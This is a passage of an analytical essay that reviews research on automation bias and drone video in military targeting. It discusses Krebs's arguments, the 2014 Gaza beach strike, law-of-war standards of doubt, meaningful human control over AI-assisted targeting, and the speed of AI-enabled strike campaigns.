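Krebs argues that people regard technology as neutral and therefore examine its output less closely than information from a human source. Participants in the Israeli research were more willing to act on information from humans, which contradicts her argument in the setting tested. At West Point, the source made little difference, with cadets changing their answers in 6.5% of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1% with a human one.

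The Australian results give more support to her argument about video. Trainees relied on what they saw and gave little weight to the text beside it. They were very confident in their decisions, even when wrong, and more so with blurred footage than with clear footage. That fits her view that moving images hold attention and make people surer than they should be. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because nobody made the same decisions without video, and the labels were too unreliable to deserve much attention anyway.

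None of these results is evidence for or against deskilling. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, far too short for anyone to lose a skill.

### Which differences could explain the findings

Apart from the reliability of the advice, expertise is the best-supported explanation for why some studies find automation bias and others don't. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared studies of people using AI to analyse data in fields such as healthcare. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine had recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias had tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Studies that did find bias among experts doing realistic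 tasks had much weaker evidence for it.

This fits the difference between the cadets and the public, but the comparison is loose. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, so their poor results may be due to haste as much as ignorance. The review also covers no targeting decisions, and a cadet who has just learned to recognise three features of an aircraft lacks the expertise of an experienced doctor.

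The timing of advice probably matters too. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view of their own. Everyone in the West Point study had to commit to an answer first, which may itself have protected them from relying too much on the AI. An officer who starts the day with a list of targets proposed by software has no earlier judgement of their own. The study also did not test for errors of omission.

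Time pressure may affect how people respond to AI recommendations, but these experiments largely didn't test it. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the viewing time and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of time alone isn't clear. Some Australian trainees found their clips too slow and felt no urgency.

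Repeated use could raise or lower trust. The Australian trainees distrusted the labels after seeing a mistake, but an officer who sees none for months might stop checking. In Shereshevsky's example, human analysts find a hundred targets in a year and an AI system generates fifty a day. At that pace, tiredness might affect officers' decisions more than their opinion of AI does. Ziadeh and Knoche note that people who search images for long periods can become tired and look only at what the software highlights. Experiments with ten or twelve decisions in one sitting reveal little about how soldiers would make their thousandth, and researchers have yet to follow soldiers over months of use.

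Nobody died from a wrong answer in these experiments, so claims about how people act when the stakes are real are mostly speculation. An officer might check a recommendation more carefully for fear of killing civilians, or less carefully for fear of an attack. Military history includes examples of people wrongly rejecting a system's output and wrongly relying on it. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system killed three people. Its automated identification failed, and established practice was to default to the automated settings.

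The effect of rank is just as uncertain. The American and Australian participants were still in training, so the results may not hold for a colonel who has approved hundreds of strikes. Senior officers have more experience, but they may be further from the raw evidence.

Individual psychology may not be the main problem. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a military instructs operators to accept recommendations, bad strikes can follow even when nobody involved is biased. They think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets from a system called Lavender were probably wrong, and that the way Lavender was used reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. A survey of individual soldiers would not detect such a problem.

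None of these experiments tested live video. The Australian experiment used recorded clips of a single staged encounter, whereas drone crews may watch someone for hours while messages arrive from elsewhere. Krebs claims that the video crowds out those messages. Testing this would require giving participants reports from outside the video, but the only competing information in the Australian experiment was the labels, which described objects already on the screen.

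### Presenting a recommendation

The Israeli results suggest that source data makes soldiers more willing to act on an AI recommendation. Whether it also helps them spot bad recommendations probably depends on the task. Ziadeh and Knoche found that explanations of how a system works overall were more useful for predictions from data than for text or images, which people could check themselves. In some studies, such explanations only added to the workload. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs prompted users to verify the output independently, and explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

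Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the recommendation also looks promising. Ziadeh and Knoche report that this can lead to more appropriate reliance and more accurate decisions. But it takes time, and speed is one of the main reasons armed forces want these systems.

Statements about reliability need particular care. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, against 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and paying attention to testing is sensible, but the cadets were responding to a reassuring description that was unrelated to the adviser's performance.

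## What her findings imply for the law and for human control

A commander who believes a false report can kill civilians without breaking the law of armed conflict. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the information available when the commander decided, provided the commander took feasible steps to check it. Anything that shapes a commander's information or confidence therefore affects whether the attack counts as lawful.

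Krebs identifies three ways in which aerial visuals affect a commander's legal judgments. They supply the facts to which the commander applies the law, such as how many bystanders are near a target. They change which precautions count as feasible, because an armed force that owns a drone has less excuse for not looking. They also affect how certain the commander feels, which matters because the law allows attacks despite some doubt but does not specify how much.

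### Four boys on a Gaza beach

On 16 July 2014, eight days into a war between Israel and Hamas, an Israeli attack in Gaza killed four boys from the Bakr family, three aged ten and one eleven, and injured four other children. Israeli forces had intelligence that Hamas operatives would gather at a compound in Gaza harbour, where they had hit a container the day before, suspecting that it held ammunition. They used drones to watch the site. At about four in the afternoon, the operators saw several figures run into the compound, classified them as Hamas operatives and fired. The first missile killed one boy. The others fled towards the public beach, where a second missile killed three more.

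The decisive finding, that the figures were adult fighters, came from the drone video. Journalists at a nearby hotel had taken photographs minutes earlier that, in Krebs's view, clearly show children. The Attorney General's office agreed that an observer on the ground could easily have seen this, but held that the attack must be legally judged from the position of the person who approved it, who had the view from the air. An intelligence officer testified that children and adults run differently and described "a feeling we hit adults". The only visible sign in the state's account is that the figures moved swiftly, which fits children on a beach at least as well as adult fighters.

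Krebs's claim that the drone visuals generated the threat is a little too strong, since intelligence had already told the operators whom to expect. They also believed that only Hamas members could enter the compound, and they had in mind a recent Hamas attack on an Israeli base at Zikim. (Krebs's article dates that attack to 7 August, three weeks after the strike, so the date must be wrong.) The video led the operators to see particular people as the targets they expected.

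The state then relied on the same video to show that its forces had taken precautions, stressing in its response to a Supreme Court petition that they had used a visual aid to make sure no civilians were present. It also cited a military expert who had reviewed the footage and found it "very difficult to identify that these are not adults". Krebs asks why the forces then chose video as their main way of checking for civilians.

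A check is informative only if its result would probably have been different had the people been civilians. If children look the same as adults on the video, seeing no children is no evidence that there are none. Krebs suspects that the close view also hid children nearby, since the operators reported three or four figures and the missiles hit eight. Nobody used the drones to check whether the compound really had a fence and a guarded gate, which the video might have shown. It is harder to say whether the forces could feasibly have done more, because they did not have the hotel photographs and waiting would have risked losing the targets.

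After the first missile, the operators radioed that they weren't sure where the compound ended and were worried that firing on the beach would endanger civilians. As far as Krebs can tell, nobody answered them before the second missile. She thinks the operators' certainty about what was on the screen outweighed their doubt about what lay outside it, because they never questioned whether the fleeing figures were fighters. Haste or poor communication could have led to the same events.

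The military closed the case in 2015, finding no violation of Israeli or international law. The Supreme Court rejected the petition in 2022 after seeing confidential intelligence that the families could not see. Krebs objects that one misread image could satisfy every legal requirement. Her argument doesn't depend on those decisions being wrong.

In her earlier Lieber Institute post, Krebs suggests that the existing legal duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target might include correcting for known biases in how people read drone images. This is a proposed interpretation of the law, and she cites no court or military manual that has adopted it.

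### How much doubt the law allows

Under Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of these rules, an attacker who is in doubt must treat a person as a civilian. In practice armed forces attack despite some doubt, and the treaty sets no precise limit. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that there is no fixed threshold. The more valuable the target, the more doubt a commander may accept. They express this as a comparison:

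value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

The probability on the left includes the chance that the commander has identified the target correctly, and the probability on the right includes the chance of a mistake.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against putting numbers into the formula, but an invented example makes Krebs's objection easier to see. Suppose an attack is certain to succeed if the target is genuine, and killing civilians by mistake would be four times as bad as the military gain would be good. The attack then passes the test only if the chance of a correct identification is above 80%. A commander who feels 95% sure will attack. But if identifications from footage of that quality are correct only 60% of the time, the expected harm (1.6) far exceeds the expected gain (0.6), and the commander has no way of noticing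 that the attack fails the test. Overconfidence makes the commander both overestimate the expected gain and underestimate the expected harm.

Krebs objects that this model treats commanders as rational actors who weigh seemingly objective information. Schmitt and Schauss call it a "cognitive framework", but she considers it an analytical one because it leaves out how people think under pressure. For example, they write that live drone video of an insurgent commander entering a building will probably give more certainty than an informant's tip that is several days old. Fresh information is usually better, but if some of the certainty comes from the vividness of the video, the formula offers no way to subtract it.

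Her criticism identifies a real omission, but Schmitt and Schauss set out what a commander should weigh, and evidence that people weigh it badly doesn't show that their framework is wrong. They call their ideas tentative, leave the judgement to a "reasonable" commander, and concede that they may have neglected key factors. They are also stricter about precautions than the formula suggests. They say that even after identifying a target well enough to attack, a commander must use feasible means to resolve any doubt that goes beyond speculation. On the beach, that duty would have been a reason to answer the operators before firing again, unless the military disadvantage of waiting was excessive compared with the risk to civilians.

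Krebs asks for the framework to account for bias, which Schmitt and Schauss could accept without conceding much. The "reasonable" commander is a harder problem for both sides. If most trained officers would over-trust the same video, a court that asks what a reasonable officer would have done may excuse the mistake. Anna Greipl of the Geneva Academy makes a related argument in *Deciding with AI Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), that legal experts tend to assume a rational, unbiased decision-maker who controls the technology, and that this assumption fits neither real officers nor the AI systems that influence them.

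### When approval falls short of control

Krebs's article on drones contains no full argument about AI and meaningful human control. The following version combines her work with that of others:

1. Control is meaningful only if the person approving a strike is able to judge it and stop it.
2. That person knows the target mainly through what a machine presents. Krebs documents this for drone imagery. For AI, Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reports of Israeli operations since October 2023 that such systems increasingly help to identify, select and nominate targets.
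3. The machine's output leaves things out, and the person often can't tell what. This is Krebs's central claim about aerial visuals. Extending it to AI is an inference, though a modest one, since a bare score of 85 per cent reveals less about its basis than a video does.
4. The person may trust the output too much to look for what is missing. Krebs takes this from other people's experiments, and the research on soldiers gives it only mixed support.
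5. Even a sceptical person may lack the time or the means to check.

So someone can approve a strike without being able to judge it. This is true even if soldiers distrust AI, because an officer who can't check a recommendation has no more real control when rejecting it on a hunch than when accepting it on one. The argument shows only that control can fail in this way, not how often it does.

Krebs came close to making this argument on a conference panel in Canberra. According to Breaking Defense's *Aussies grappling with AI’s role in cyber threat decision making*, she described human control as a matter of degree and said, "the question is, what can this human do?" She asked how one person could respond to targets generated by 300 drones at once. Her remarks support the point about time, but they are expert opinion rather than a research finding.

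She also said that AI algorithms develop in ways nobody can trace, which would leave life-and-death decisions unaccountable. A model's internal reasoning is hard to trace, but her claim goes too far, because a military can stop a model from changing after testing, record what it recommended, and hold the approving officer responsible.

Her other remark drew on interviews with intelligence analysts, who worried that their skills were eroding as AI took over much of the collection and analysis. This is the closest she has come to offering evidence that AI causes deskilling. But Breaking Defense does not report how many interviews there were, and the analysts' concern is not a measure of actual skill loss.

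The same article wrongly describes a US-led agreement on military AI as requiring a human to make the final decision to fire a weapon. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), calls for the use of AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". It also covers systems that operate without further human intervention after activation. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the declaration is not legally binding and creates no new obligations. Steene helped to develop the declaration.

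The declaration says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This provision is closer to Krebs's concerns than a rule that a human must make the final decision, because an officer could satisfy that rule by pressing a button every two seconds. In September 2026, witnesses before the US Congress similarly said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

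### Krebs's five recommendations

Krebs ends her article with five recommendations for armed forces that rely on aerial visuals. She doesn't test any of them, so the evidence for each has to come from her cases and other research.

Krebs wants armed forces to show the limits of the images, including blind spots and what a sensor can't detect. On the Gaza beach, a notice that the video could not distinguish children from adults would have undermined the conclusion that no civilians were present. But such notices must be accurate, because people may act on an unfounded one, as the West Point cadets did.

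Krebs also wants disagreements about what an image shows to reach the person who decides. Her cases support this, though they suggest it isn't enough. The Gaza operators voiced their doubts over the radio, and the navigator at Kunduz questioned the target, but nobody with the power to stop either attack resolved those doubts beforehand. Her earlier post goes further and proposes a rigorous interagency review to produce alternative interpretations.

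Another recommendation is to compare video routinely with other sources and make those sources more prominent. The emergency-management experiment gives this some support, because commanders missed changes that their video did not show. In the beach strike, however, the misleading information included the intelligence reports and the belief in a guarded gate, and making those more prominent could have strengthened the mistake. Analysts therefore also need to use the video to test the intelligence.

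Training has the most official backing. The Pentagon's 2022 plan on civilian harm orders a review of training for imagery analysts, and the declaration on military AI also calls for training. The evidence that training works is mixed. Student participants in Skitka's research who were warned about possible errors followed fewer wrong instructions, but they were no better at noticing events the automated system had missed. Those missed events are the closer parallel to a school or hospital that no system has flagged.

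Finally, Krebs wants investigators to examine how people and machines interacted, and to compare what commanders expected with what happened. Of her proposals, this one needs the least prior evidence, because the investigations would themselves provide evidence. Israeli investigators of the Al-Samouni shelling, for instance, never examined why commanders misread the image. In her earlier post, Krebs adds that accountability should shift from individuals to organisations, so that people report their mistakes without fear. That might produce more honest reports, but it could also protect careless people.

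Such investigations need records, which may not exist. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that a senior US official boasted about AI's help in identifying targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024. US Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* recommends designing tools with friction that makes operators reflect before they accept a recommendation. Friction, second opinions and cross-checks all take time, but armed forces adopt these systems largely to save time.

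### The objection from speed and scale

In the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and settled after three weeks at 300 to 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 by 9 April. Senior US officials said that Maven, an AI decision-support system, helped to identify the top targets and choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* attributes the figure of 5,000 to US intelligence officials. That figure presumably describes what the system could handle, since the campaign averaged little more than 300 targets a day.

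These totals don't show how long anyone spent on each target. One officer approving 400 strikes in a twelve-hour shift would have less than two minutes for each, while twenty officers sharing the work would have 36. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance.

Less automation would not necessarily mean more scrutiny. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from one company's satellites. Without software, people would never look at most of the images. Analysts still have to validate the labels that Maven's AI produces, although the system makes this quick.

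Shereshevsky thinks the pace and scale of targeting pose a more profound risk than how individuals respond to recommendations. He and Yuval Shany point out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. Armed forces have often left such targets alone, sometimes because they could not attack them all. If software finds far more lawful targets, destruction can grow enormously even when every recommendation is correct and no officer is biased. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether states fighting a bitter urban war would have destroyed just as much without AI.

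Speed may also make bias worse. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, with advice from AI. The advice improved the experts' performance overall, but the researchers also found a 7% rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate. Time pressure made this bias more severe but not more frequent. It is unknown whether officers choosing targets would react the same way.

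An error can also get past an unbiased reviewer. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a strike on a primary school in the city of Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils, according to Klare. Rudaw, citing *The New York Times*, reports that a leaked military investigation suggested the cause was outdated data in Maven, which had failed to flag that a former military compound was now a school. If that is right, even a careful officer could have approved the strike, because the information on the screen was wrong. Displaying the age of the data and checking it against recent images might have prevented the attack, and Krebs recommends similar measures.

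Her recommendations therefore answer part of the objection. Software can easily show the limits and age of the data for every target, but second opinions can't keep up with hundreds of targets a day unless an armed force adds reviewers or strikes less often. A cap on how many strikes one person may approve in a shift would follow from her question about 300 drones, but it isn't among her five recommendations. Greipl, in Articles of War, thinks time restrictions may help but probably won't be enough, because assumptions built into the software would still influence its users.

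None of the five deals with very large numbers of accurate, lawful strikes. To address these, Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law could presume an AI-assisted strike illegal once civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" would be hard to define and that the defending side might respond by placing more fighters among civilians.

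Either approach would require armed forces to accept delay or restraint, but some military lawyers are arguing for the opposite. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a movement among lawyers preparing for large-scale, potentially existential war, who favour operational speed and military discretion over outside scrutiny and extensive norms of civilian protection. In a passage Krebs quotes from its law of war manual, the Pentagon already assures commanders that the law does not prevent them from acting "at the speed of relevance".
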